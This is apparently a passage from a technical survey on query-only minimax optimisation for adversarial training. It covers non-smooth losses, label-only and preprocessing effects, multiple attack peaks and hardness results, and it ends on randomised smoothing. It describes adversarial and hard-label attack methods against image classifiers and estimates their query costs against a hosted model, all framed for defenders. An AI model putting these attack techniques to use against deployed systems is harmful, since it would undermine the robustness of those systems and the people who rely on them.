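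Kinks where the slope drops cause an additional problem because they violate weak convexity, which many proofs for non-smooth losses assume. A loss is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes it convex. This allows the slope to jump up at a kink, but no multiple of ‖x‖² can undo a sudden drop. *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications* (Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2025) gives the example (1 − max(x, 0))², the squared error of a one-unit ReLU network whose target is 1. Its slope is 0 just below x = 0 and −2 just above. The Moreau envelope, which An and colleagues use to measure progress in the concave case, relies on weak convexity.

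### Measured values for real networks

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. L limits the slope, while ℓ limits how fast the slope changes. A ReLU network has a finite L but no finite ℓ.

The usual upper bound on L is the product of the layers' spectral norms (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Fifty layers with a norm of 3 each give a bound of 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, but a single input is unlikely to get the maximum stretch at every layer. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared this bound with the steepest slope they found at real inputs. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. In a two-dimensional problem small enough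 to search densely, the steepest slope anywhere was about 144. The steepest slope at a training point, 136, was much closer to that than the bound, 389, so measured slopes are the better guide.

Transformers are no easier to bound. Khromov and Singh note that vision transformers have no theoretical upper bound over all inputs, because attention multiplies parts of the input together. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) kept L under 10 in a 145-million-parameter language model, which reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give a usable step size.

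Direct measurements of curvature are less extreme. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input and the norm of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian norm is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. The standard network used a smooth approximation of the ReLU because a ReLU network's curvature is undefined at the kinks. The last column of the table estimates how many ascent steps an attacker would need to cross a budget of 64/255. The estimate uses the step size Wang and colleagues prescribe, 1/(6ℓ), and assumes that ℓ equals the Hessian norm and that the gradient keeps its length.

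| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Accuracy | Steps to cross the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 77.4% | 464 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 77.0% | 95 |
| Penalties on curvature and gradient | 9.9 | 154 | 77.3% | 24 |

The previous section's estimate of 71 million queries for ZO-GDMSA assumed ℓ = 1. The number of rounds grows in proportion to ℓ, so with ℓ = 6,062 and κ still at 10, the total would be about 4 × 10¹¹ queries, or $43 million on GPT-6 Luna. The true ℓ is probably larger, because it has to hold at every input and the measured values are averages over test images. Khromov and Singh found the steepest slopes near the boundary between classes, which is where attackers push inputs. Test images are still better to measure on than training images, where the 2022 paper reports gradients and Hessians less than a tenth as large.

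Penalising curvature and gradient length cut the Hessian norm in the table by a factor of 40 with almost no drop in accuracy, which suggests a remedy for anyone who trains the network. Someone with only query access can apply the same penalties to a front end, but not to the fixed model behind it.

### Losses that move in steps

Low-precision arithmetic can turn a smooth loss into a step function. *Compander-Aligned Query Geometry for Quantized Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Shu and Zhu, 2026) studies trained values that must sit on a coarse, uneven grid. One such grid is NF4, a 4-bit format for language-model weights, whose levels run from −1 to 1 and are about 0.08 apart just above zero but 0.28 apart at the top. Suppose the loss equals the weight, so the true slope is 1, and the slope is estimated from the loss at points 0.05 on either side of the weight. At a weight of 0, the two points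 round to −0.091 and 0.080, so the estimated slope is 1.7. At a weight of 0.723, both points round back to 0.723, so the estimate is 0.

Shu and Zhu fix this by moving every value exactly one grid level, up or down at random, so that rounding doesn't alter the result. In fine-tuning tests on Qwen and Llama models, this did better than ordinary probing with the same number of queries. Random directions need similar care, because *QuZO* (2025) shows that simply rounding them biases the estimate and can make training diverge. These remedies suit a provider, or a defender whose front end runs in low precision. An outsider can't see the grid inside a hosted model and can only lengthen the probe until the answers change.

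When the interface returns only a label, the loss is a single step, or Heaviside function, as *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes it. Starting from a correctly classified input, a forward difference is 0 if the label stays the same and 1/μ if it changes. A changed label therefore gives an estimate of 100 at μ = 0.01 and 1,000 at μ = 0.001, and because the slope across the step has no upper bound, even L is infinite.

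The distance from an input to the class boundary in a given direction is a smoother loss, and an attacker can find it by binary search. *Sign-OPT* (2019) calls this distance usually smooth and reduces the number of queries by testing only whether a small change of direction brings the boundary nearer. The attacker can test this with one query by moving the old distance in the new direction and checking whether the label is already wrong. The distance still has kinks where the boundary has corners, and it jumps where a direction just misses a small misclassified region. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also notes that estimating gradients from labels typically takes a substantial query budget.

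Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but a defender can assign a probability to each candidate token and minimise the average loss over prompts sampled from those probabilities. This average is a polynomial in the probabilities, so it is smooth if the individual losses are bounded. The defender still has to pick one prompt from the resulting distribution and measure its loss.

Preprocessing the input adds steps and flat regions to the loss. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessor in front of a classifier made leading label-only attacks up to seven times less effective, because most preprocessors ignore some changes to the input. Common preprocessors crop, resize, round or compress the picture. Cropping a 256 by 256 picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels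 makes the slope zero for 23% of the pixels. This wastes the part of every random probe that falls outside the crop, but it doesn't increase ℓ. Rounding and JPEG compression do create steps. Sitawarin and colleagues found attacks much more effective when the attacker knew the preprocessor, and a defender probing the same pipeline should likewise restrict the probes to changes that survive preprocessing.

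### What random smoothing optimises

Averaging a loss over nearby inputs smooths its kinks. Averaging a ReLU over the interval from z − μ to z + μ gives a function whose slope rises linearly from 0 at z = −μ to 1 at z = μ, with a curvature of 1/(2μ). The answer of 0.5 in the earlier example is the exact slope at z = 0 of a ReLU averaged over a radius of 0.005.

The same happens in d dimensions to f_μ, the ball average introduced with the unit-sphere estimator. Shi and Luo, in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, use the known result that if f is Lipschitz with constant L, then f_μ is smooth with constant

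ℓ = c√d·L/μ

for some fixed c, and f_μ differs from f by at most μL. The factor √d appears because points in a high-dimensional ball are nearly all within a distance of order μ/√d of the centre along any one direction. A kink is therefore blurred over a width of order μ/√d, which is much narrower than the ball.

A small μ therefore keeps f_μ close to the real loss but makes ℓ large. For the 192-value defence and one CIFAR-10 image together, d = 3,264. If L = 20, about the gradient length of the standard ResNet-18, and c = 1, then μ = 0.01 keeps f_μ within 0.2 of the real loss but makes ℓ about 114,000. Reducing ℓ to 100 would require μ ≈ 11, about 45 times the attacker's whole budget.

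The method then optimises the averaged loss f_μ instead of f. Shi and Luo average over x and y together, so the defender lowers the mean loss over small changes to both the defence and the attack. If f is concave in y, f_μ is too, and under strong concavity averaging shifts the worst-case loss by at most μL. The deployed system still has the original loss, so the defender should compare final candidates on f.

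The √d/μ formula doesn't apply to label-only answers, since they have no finite L. If the outsider instead adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every input value, the share of wrong answers is smooth with ℓ at most about 0.48/s², whatever the dimension. For s = 0.25, ℓ is less than 8. But the outsider is then optimising the error rate on noisy inputs, and measuring that rate accurately takes thousands of queries.

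### Goldstein stationarity

A small gradient is a poor test of progress on a loss with kinks. For f(x) = |x|, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0, so the gradient doesn't shrink even when a method is a millionth away from the minimum.

Goldstein stationarity uses the slopes in a neighbourhood instead. A point x is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients at points within a distance δ of x has length at most ε. For the function |x| with δ = 0.01, the point x = 0.005 qualifies because its neighbourhood contains slopes of both −1 and 1, which average to 0.

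The condition means little unless the radius δ is small. It doesn't require any single point in the neighbourhood to be flat, so with a δ as large as the attack budget, gradients from very different attacks could cancel. On a smooth loss, a point that satisfies the condition with δ = ε/(2ℓ) and tolerance ε/2 is also ε-stationary in the usual sense, as Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) point out in *Composite Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion with Optimal Oracle Complexity*.

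Random smoothing suits this definition because the gradient of f_μ at x is an average of gradients of f within μ of x. A point where f_μ has a small gradient is therefore also a Goldstein stationary point of f with δ = μ.

### Minimax training without smoothness

Shi and Luo apply this idea to losses that are nonconvex in x, concave in y and may have many kinks, without assuming weak convexity. Each probe moves x and y together along one random direction, and the difference in loss between its two ends gives gradient estimates for both players. In most rounds the method corrects the previous estimate using a modest batch of probes, and occasionally it computes a new estimate from a large batch. The corrections require random draws that the method can reuse, as in ZO-VRGDA.

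The query bound follows from the size of ℓ after smoothing. The defender's step is of order 1/(κ²ℓ), the same scaling as in the rough calculation for ordinary descent-ascent. Since κ = ℓ/τ, this is τ²/ℓ³, and substituting ℓ = √d·L/δ brings in a factor of d^(3/2). With d = d_x + d_y and L, τ and the initial excess loss set to 1, the strongly concave case takes

rounds × average batch = d^(3/2)δ⁻³ε⁻² × d^(3/2)δ⁻¹ε⁻¹ = d³δ⁻⁴ε⁻³.

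For d = 3,264, the first factor is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰. At δ = ε = 0.1, the total is 3.5 × 10¹⁷ queries, which would take 66 million years at 10,000 queries per minute.

Shi and Luo also give a nested method, which reruns the attack at both ends of every probe of x and has a guarantee for the worst-case loss itself. The table sets constants to 1 and compares both methods with Li and colleagues' bound for minimisation without an opponent.

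| Problem and method | Queries | At δ = ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation only, d = 3,264 | dδ⁻¹ε⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| Strongly concave, joint probes | d³δ⁻⁴ε⁻³ | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Strongly concave, nested | d_x^(7/2)d_yδ⁻³ε⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Concave, joint probes | d³δ⁻⁴ε⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Concave, nested | d_x^(11/2)d_yδ⁻⁵ε⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |

The minimisation bound matches a lower bound by Xia and Yuan, but no comparable lower bound shows that minimax problems need d³, so the factor of 10¹⁰ between the first two rows may come mostly from the proof. Randomness seems essential. Xia and Yuan list a 2026 result by Ding and Yuan that deterministic query-only methods need exponentially many queries in d to reach Goldstein stationarity, even with exact answers. Measuring every coordinate in turn works well on smooth losses, but it is deterministic, so this result applies to it when the loss has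 kinks.

Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias also drop the assumption of concavity. Their method allows for errors when the defender evaluates the worst-case loss by running an attack. Under Li and colleagues' conversion, the method needs on the order of d_x^(3/2)δ⁻¹ε⁻⁴ evaluations. For the 192-value defence, that is about 2.7 × 10⁸ complete attacks, each of which has to come close enough to the true maximum.

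Shi and Luo ran small experiments, training a linear classifier on three standard datasets with 22, 123 and 300 features while an opponent shifted 15% of the training examples by the same vector. Both methods lowered the worst-case loss, but Shi and Luo report no comparison with other methods. Batches of 100 and 1,000 probes were enough for the joint method, whereas the theorem's formula gives about 390,000 on average for the 123-feature dataset, with constants of 1 and δ = ε = 0.1.

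The experiments also don't match the theory. The classifier uses the hinge loss, max(1 − margin, 0), which is convex in the opponent's shift, not concave. The only part of the loss that violates weak convexity is a penalty on the weights, and its coefficient is so small that it can never add more than about 10⁻⁷. The results therefore show that the methods can work on a loss with kinks, but they give little evidence of how the methods perform on deep networks or in the cases the theorems were designed for.

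### Telling kinks, jumps and curvature apart

A practitioner can test an unfamiliar loss by measuring the slope on each side of a point along a random direction u:

s₊ = [f(y + μu) − f(y)] / μ and s₋ = [f(y) − f(y − μu)] / μ.

Doing this at 50 points with three values of μ, each half the previous one, takes 350 queries. The useful measurements are the disagreement |s₊ − s₋| and how it changes as μ shrinks. Many points are needed because a single one can mislead. In the ReLU example, the disagreement at z = −0.005 is 0.5 with μ = 0.01 but falls to 0 with μ = 0.005 because the probe no longer crosses the kink.

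| When μ is halved | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements roughly halve everywhere | Ordinary curvature | Keep the method and set step sizes from the measured curvature |
| The largest stay the same size but become rarer | Kinks from ReLUs or max-pooling | Fix μ and optimise the smoothed loss |
| The largest double and become rarer, and most differences are exactly zero | Jumps from labels or rounding | Change the loss, or step along the grid |
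| They double nearly everywhere and change sign on repetition | Noise in the answers | Use a larger μ or average more answers |
| Differences stay zero for the same input values at every μ | Preprocessing that discards them | Probe only the values that survive |

For ordinary curvature, the disagreement divided by μ estimates the curvature along u. Random directions can miss the most sharply curved ones, so the measurement is worth repeating along the estimated gradient, which the next step will follow. Many small, closely spaced kinks also look like curvature, and a practitioner can treat them as curvature as long as μ stays well above their spacing.

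If estimates change sharply with μ because the loss has kinks, shrinking μ further only makes them depend on which side of a kink the point is on. It is better to choose an acceptable neighbourhood size first, perhaps a tenth of the attack budget, and keep μ at that size for the whole run. Using more random directions then reduces the scatter in the estimates.

Averaging more exact zeros adds no information, so the defender needs a different loss. It can use scores if the interface offers them, or otherwise a loss such as the boundary distance or the noisy error rate. A flat loss is not evidence of robustness, since the model may give a wrong answer just beyond the probed points.

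These tests are worth repeating during training. Khromov and Singh found that in small ReLU networks, the steepest measured slope increased by a factor of 40 to 63 between initialisation and the end of training. A step size that was safe for an untrained front end may therefore be far too long for a trained one.

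## Checking whether the attacker's problem is concave

Most guarantees for gradient-free minimax methods assume that the loss is concave in the attacker's perturbation y, so that repeatedly increasing the loss from any starting point leads to the worst attack. A neural network's loss is not concave in its input, even where it is smooth.

### Where the extra peaks come from

Between its kinks, a ReLU network computes each class's score as a linear function of the input. The usual loss, −log p, is convex in those scores, so between the kinks it is also convex in y. Even so, a linear classifier with two classes has a single worst attack, because there is only one wrong class to move towards. With three or more classes, there may be several worst attacks.

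Suppose the attacker controls one value y between −1 and 1. The correct class has score 0, and two wrong classes have scores 4y − 2 and −3y − 2. The loss is then

f(y) = log(1 + e^(4y−2) + e^(−3y−2)).

The loss is 2.13 at y = 1 and 1.31 at y = −1, and it falls to about 0.24 near y = 0. An attacker who starts below y = −0.04 climbs to the lower peak, and 48% of uniformly random starts lie there. The classifier is wrong at both peaks, but a defender who sees only the lower one underestimates the worst-case loss by 0.81.

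### How high the peaks are

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the best-known study of these peaks, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient and projects back into the budget. Here the budget limited the change to each pixel value. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

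The perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget and nearly at right angles to each other. Along the line between two of them, the loss was convex and lowest in the middle, but even there it was well above the loss at a random point. The peaks were therefore separate but similar in height, which suggests that an attacker who finds any of them has nearly found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their searches could have missed a much higher, isolated peak.

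Cevher's later slides in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* show the same pattern. Perturbations found from different starting points stay clearly separated, while their losses cluster far above the loss on the unaltered image.

An attack can reach a high peak in −log p without fooling the classifier. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) compares two attacks on a four-class classifier. The first gives the correct class probability 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the classifier errs, with a loss of 0.71. The second gives the correct class 0.26 and the others 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the loss is higher, at 1.35, but the classifier is still right.

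*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the two players different objectives. Its attack, BETA, takes each wrong class in turn, maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, and keeps the result with the largest difference. The defender still minimises −log p. On CIFAR-10, BETA needs nine searches per image, which is a serious drawback when every step uses queries.

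### When a defensive step raises the worst-case loss

Several equally bad attacks also cause trouble for the defender. Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the defender's step, gives the slope of g in a direction v as

slope of g along v = max over all worst attacks y* of v · ∇ₓf(x, y*).

If there is only one worst attack, the gradient of g is the gradient of f at that attack, and a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers g. If there are several, a step that weakens one can strengthen another.

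Take a defender with two values and

g(x) = max(x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ − 2x₂).

Both branches are 0 at the origin. The gradient of the first is (1, 2), so a step of size η against it leads to (−η, −2η). The first branch falls to −5η, but the second rises to 3η, so the worst-case loss also rises to 3η, however small η is. Moving to (−η, 0) would lower both branches by η.

Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that any single worst attack with a nonzero gradient gives a descent direction. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They proposed a replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several attacks per training example and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looks for the best weighted combination of their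 gradients. In the example above, equal weights on (1, 2) and (1, −2) give (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both branches.

The correction has had a limited effect in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and that robustness rose faster early in training. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports the faster rise for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales values inside the network. PGD still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a result the paper says current theory cannot explain. Cevher, one of its authors, told students that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

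Exact ties are rare, but near-ties have the same effect when steps are long. If the defender starts at (0, 0.01) in the example, the first branch is the only worst one and its gradient is correct. But a step of η = 0.1 overshoots the tie and raises g from 0.02 to 0.28. From this starting point, a step lowers g only if η is below about 0.013.

Training can also fail because the attacker stops at a point that isn't the worst case. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the loss at the starting weights is max(y, 0)² for y between −1 and 1. The worst attack is y = 1, but the loss is flat for every y below 0, so an attacker who starts there never moves. The defender's gradient is also zero there, so training stops even though the worst-case loss is 1.

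### Players who chase each other

Descent-ascent can also cycle. Let f(x, y) = xy, where y lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |x|, so the defender should settle at x = 0. But the defender lowers x whenever y is positive, and the attacker lowers y whenever x is negative, so each keeps reacting to the other.

The players start at (0.5, 0), both with step size 0.1. If they move simultaneously, as in ZO-GDA, each round multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so after 100 rounds they are 64% further from (0, 0). If they take turns, as in ZO-Min-Max, x² + y² − 0.1xy never changes, and they circle (0, 0) about once every 63 rounds without getting closer.

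Estimating the gradients doesn't help, because xy is linear in each variable, so a finite difference returns the exact slope. Farzin and colleagues show that gradient-free methods can reach a neighbourhood of the solution that their gradient-based counterparts find, but only where those counterparts converge.

The cycling here stops if both players take an extragradient step, which ZO-GDEGA uses for the attacker. Each round then multiplies x² + y² by 0.9901, so the distance to (0, 0) falls by 39% over 100 rounds.

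The loss xy is concave in y but not strongly concave, and the tie in the previous example can also arise in a concave problem. Strong concavity rules out ties by making the worst attack unique, and it rules out cycling when the defender's steps are short enough.

### What the hardness results rule out

For general losses, the difficulty goes beyond any particular algorithm. The hardness results concern approximate local equilibria, at which neither player can gain more than ε to first order:

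∇ₓf · (x − x′) ≤ ε and ∇ᵧf · (y′ − y) ≤ ε for all allowed x′ and y′.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that such a point always exists for smooth losses, but that finding one is PPAD-hard if the players' choices are jointly constrained. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that joint constraints make the problem hard even when f is bilinear, like xy.

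Joint constraints are unusual in adversarial training, where the attacker's budget normally doesn't depend on the defence. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even without joint constraints, when every variable ranges from 0 to 1. No algorithm can therefore find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

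Nonconvex minimisation is easier because every successful step lowers the loss, and the loss has a lower bound. Bernasconi and Castiglioni describe descent-ascent as a search with no such measure of progress, which fits the cycling practitioners see.

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when each player controls only one number, the problem is at least as hard as anything in CLS, a subclass of PPAD that also has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The paper measures the error, ε, by how far a projected descent-ascent step moves the players. Any deterministic method that receives values and gradients needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, so making ε 100 times smaller takes about ten times as many. This bound is mild, but it rules out any method as fast as binary search, which needs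 only a few more queries for each extra digit of accuracy. The paper also cites a 2026 proof that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

These results also apply to methods that use only function values. The 1/√ε bound, like the earlier lower bounds for deterministic gradient methods, covers deterministic query-only methods. PPAD-hardness applies because someone with the code for f could run it to answer a query-only method's queries, so a method that was fast on every smooth loss would give a fast algorithm for the PPAD-hard problem.

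The attacker's search is also hard on its own. März (2023) proves in *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning* that verifying a ReLU network against adversarial examples is NP-hard, so no known method can verify every network efficiently.

These are worst-case results. The proofs rely on special losses that encode hard search problems, and the problem for a trained network may be much easier. A defender also needs only a defence whose worst-case loss is acceptably low, which doesn't have to be an equilibrium.

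### Restoring a single peak

The most direct repair, due to Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, is a penalty like ZO-AGP's, but with a fixed strength λ:

f(x, y) − (λ/2)‖y‖².

If f is smooth with constant ℓ, its upward curvature is at most ℓ. Any λ above ℓ therefore makes the penalised loss strongly concave in y, with constant at least λ − ℓ. With λ = 2ℓ, the penalised loss has smoothness constant at most 3ℓ and strong concavity constant at least ℓ, so κ is at most 3.

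As in ZO-AGP, the penalty keeps attacks short. At the worst penalised attack y, the gradient of f cancels the penalty's gradient, so the gradient of f has length λ‖y‖. If the gradient of f has length G at y = 0, it has length at most G + ℓ‖y‖ at y, so λ‖y‖ ≤ G + ℓ‖y‖. For λ = 2ℓ, this gives ‖y‖ ≤ G/ℓ.

If the budget is small enough, the loss has a single peak even without a penalty. When ρ is below G/(2ℓ), the gradient's norm exceeds ℓρ throughout the budget, so any peak must lie on the edge, with the gradient pointing straight outward. To show that there is only one, we can add a penalty just strong enough to cancel the gradient at a peak. Its strength exceeds ℓ, so the penalised loss is strongly concave and has its only maximum at that peak. The penalty is the same everywhere on the edge and smaller inside, so every other allowed perturbation has a lower loss. The worst attack is therefore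 unique, and Danskin's theorem gives the defender the correct gradient.

The next table applies both formulas to the CIFAR-100 networks from *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, with the average Hessian norm as ℓ. Percentages are shares of the 64/255 budget.

| Training | Largest budget with one guaranteed peak | Longest attack with λ = 2ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0016 (0.6%) | 0.0032 (1.3%) |
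| Adversarial | 0.0080 (3.2%) | 0.016 (6.4%) |
| Penalties on curvature and gradient | 0.032 (13%) | 0.064 (26%) |

Neither guarantee covers the full budget for any of these networks. The formulas are conservative because they assume the sharpest curvature in every direction, but a defender who relies on a penalty should still check how large the resulting perturbations are. Reducing λ makes them larger, but strong concavity is no longer guaranteed once λ falls to ℓ.

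No penalty coefficient λ makes the attacker's problem concave for every ReLU network. For example, two ReLUs can produce the loss |y|, and |y| − (λ/2)y² has two equal peaks, at y = 1/λ and y = −1/λ, however large λ is.

### Conditions weaker than concavity

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Alternating Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms*, replace concavity with the PŁ condition described earlier:

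‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ 2τ [max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)].

The condition allows ties between worst attacks but rules out lower peaks and flat regions where an attacker could get stuck.

For a smooth loss, the condition also removes the problem with ties, because it forces all worst attacks to give the defender the same gradient. Suppose two of them gave different gradients. If the defender moved a small distance δ in a suitable direction, one attack would fall below the new maximum by an amount proportional to δ. The attacker's gradient at that attack would be at most ℓδ, so its square would be at most ℓ²δ², which is too small to satisfy the inequality when δ is small enough.

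The method in the paper, ZO-AGDA, takes turns like ZO-Min-Max but estimates each gradient from a single random direction, so a round takes four queries. The abstract gives the number of queries as order ε⁻², which leaves out the dimension and κ. The proof needs

β ≤ 1/(4d_yL) and α ≤ β/(32κ²), where L = ℓ(1 + κ/2),

and α must also be at most 1/(10d_xL). When the attacker's dimension dominates, the number of rounds in the guarantee grows as κ³d_yε⁻². For the earlier example with ℓ = 1, κ = 10, d_y = 3,072 and d_x = 192, α is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Lowering the worst-case loss by 1 while its gradient has length 0.1 would then take about 4 × 10¹¹ queries. That is between the earlier estimates for ZO-GDMSA and ZO-GDA under strong concavity.

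The PŁ condition is unlikely to hold for attacks on a network. Xu and colleagues mention evidence that very large networks satisfy it with respect to their weights, but an attacker changes the input. The analysis also places no limit on y, while real attacks have a budget. A single lower local maximum inside the budget breaks the condition, because the gradient there is zero but the loss is below its global maximum.

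Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, say that the global version of a related condition is often too restrictive. They require it only where the attacker's loss is near its maximum, in a region that may shrink as the defender approaches a stationary point. In their example, the loss is −x² sin y, and y ranges from 0 to somewhat past π/2. The loss is highest at y = 0, but its slope in y is also zero at y = π/2, where the loss is lowest. The condition fails there but holds for y up to π/6. An attacker still has to reach the region where the condition holds, and Lu and Wang try to stay in it by starting each search from the previous attack. Their method uses gradients, so a query-only version would have to estimate them.

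Extragradient methods rely on a different kind of structure. According to Lu and Wang, their guarantees for nonconvex-nonconcave problems typically assume a weak Minty solution. This is a point z* = (x*, y*) that the players never move away from too strongly. If F = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf) and z = (x, y), the condition is

F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ −(r/2)‖F(z)‖² for every z,

where r is a small constant. For xy, the left side is exactly 0 when z* = (0, 0), so the condition holds. For a deep network it is nearly impossible to check, because z* is unknown and the inequality has to hold at every point.

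### Why adversarial training often works anyway

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attacker's search is inexact, yet adversarial training still produces networks that resist the kind of attack used in their training.

One reason is that successive errors can cancel. In the two-branch example, the first step raises g to 3η. The second branch is now the worst, so the defender steps against its gradient, (1, −2), and arrives at (−2η, 0). There g is −2η, the same value that two steps in the ideal direction would have reached.

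This depends on the attacker switching branches. If the branches are two separate peaks and each search starts from the previous attack, the attacker may stay on the first peak. If it does, the loss the defender measures falls by 5η every round while the true worst-case loss rises by 3η. ZO-GDMSA starts each search from the previous attack to save queries, so a fresh random start is worth using for some searches.

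The gradients from two different attacks may also have a positive inner product, in which case a step against one gradient weakens both attacks to first order. In the example the inner product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, which is why the step does harm. März studied the cosines between weight gradients on ImageNet and concluded that adversarial training succeeds as a form of data augmentation, even without Danskin's guarantee.

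It also helps that the peaks Mądry and colleagues found have similar heights, because missing the highest one then makes little difference to the measured loss. But those results come from attackers with exact gradients. An attacker who takes only a few steps using rough gradient estimates may stop well below any peak. The success of ordinary adversarial training is therefore only partial evidence that the query-only version will work.

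### Checks during training

If the loss is concave, its value halfway between any two attacks is at least the average of their losses, so any pair of attacks can be used to test concavity. The two peaks in the three-class example fail this test because their losses average 1.72 but the loss halfway between them is 0.24. When the losses of both attacks are already known, the test takes one more query, or more if noisy answers need averaging. A single failure proves that the loss isn't concave, but passing for a few pairs is only weak evidence that it is.

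Restarts show how much the extra peaks matter. If 5% of random starts reach the highest peak, it takes 59 starts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Ten ascent steps with 192 directions each take 1,930 queries, so 20 starts on each of 100 images take about 3.9 million queries, which cost about $390 on GPT-6 Luna at the earlier rate. A wide spread in the final losses could come from separate peaks or from poor gradient estimates. Repeating the search from the same start with new directions helps to distinguish the two. If the spread is still as wide, the gradient estimates are probably the cause.

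The defender can also keep a pool of past attacks and remeasure their losses after each update, which takes one query per attack. If an update weakens the current attack but raises an older attack's loss above the previous maximum, the defender should shorten the step or combine the two gradients, as DDi does. Old attacks that regain their strength at regular intervals are a sign of cycling.

Finally, the defender should compare weak and strong attacks throughout training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a weak attack that changes every input value by the full budget in a single step, which works well only if the loss is nearly linear. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Cevher. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. "Best" and "last" are two saved versions of the same model.

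| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained, best | 81.96% | 94.26% | 42.64% | 42.66% | 40.30% | 41.56% |
| FGSM-trained, last | 75.43% | 94.22% | 1.49% | 1.62% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| PGD-trained, best | 83.71% | 51.98% | 46.74% | 45.91% | 43.64% | 44.36% |
| PGD-trained, last | 83.21% | 47.39% | 39.90% | 39.45% | 40.21% | 42.62% |

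The last FGSM-trained model is almost useless against stronger attacks, but its accuracy under FGSM barely changed. The model is more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, which is a warning sign even without a stronger attack. A true worst-case attack could never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

Researchers call this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. Adding a random perturbation before the FGSM step seemed to prevent it, but the overfitting returned at larger budgets, according to an abstract by de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) on Five AI's *Research Publications* page. A query-only defender faces a similar risk when training against attacks with few steps or few directions.

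Switching to a different attack can lower accuracy more than adding steps. For the best PGD-trained model, going from 10 to 40 steps lowers accuracy by 0.83 percentage points, while switching to BETA lowers it by 3.1, though BETA's nine searches take more steps in total. The ranking of attacks can also change during training. The last PGD-trained model does better against APGD than against ordinary PGD, so the defender should count an image as robust only if the model withstands every attack tried on it.

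## Training a protective front end for a fixed model

Researchers have used queries to train front ends for image classifiers, but the best-known methods leave out the attacker's search. In these methods, the defender adds random noise to every input, trains a denoiser to remove it, and derives a robustness guarantee from how consistent the fixed model's outputs are.

### How noise produces a guarantee

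Randomised smoothing sends many noisy copies of an input to a classifier and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every input value, no attack shorter than R can change that answer. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, give the radius, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived in 2019, as

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

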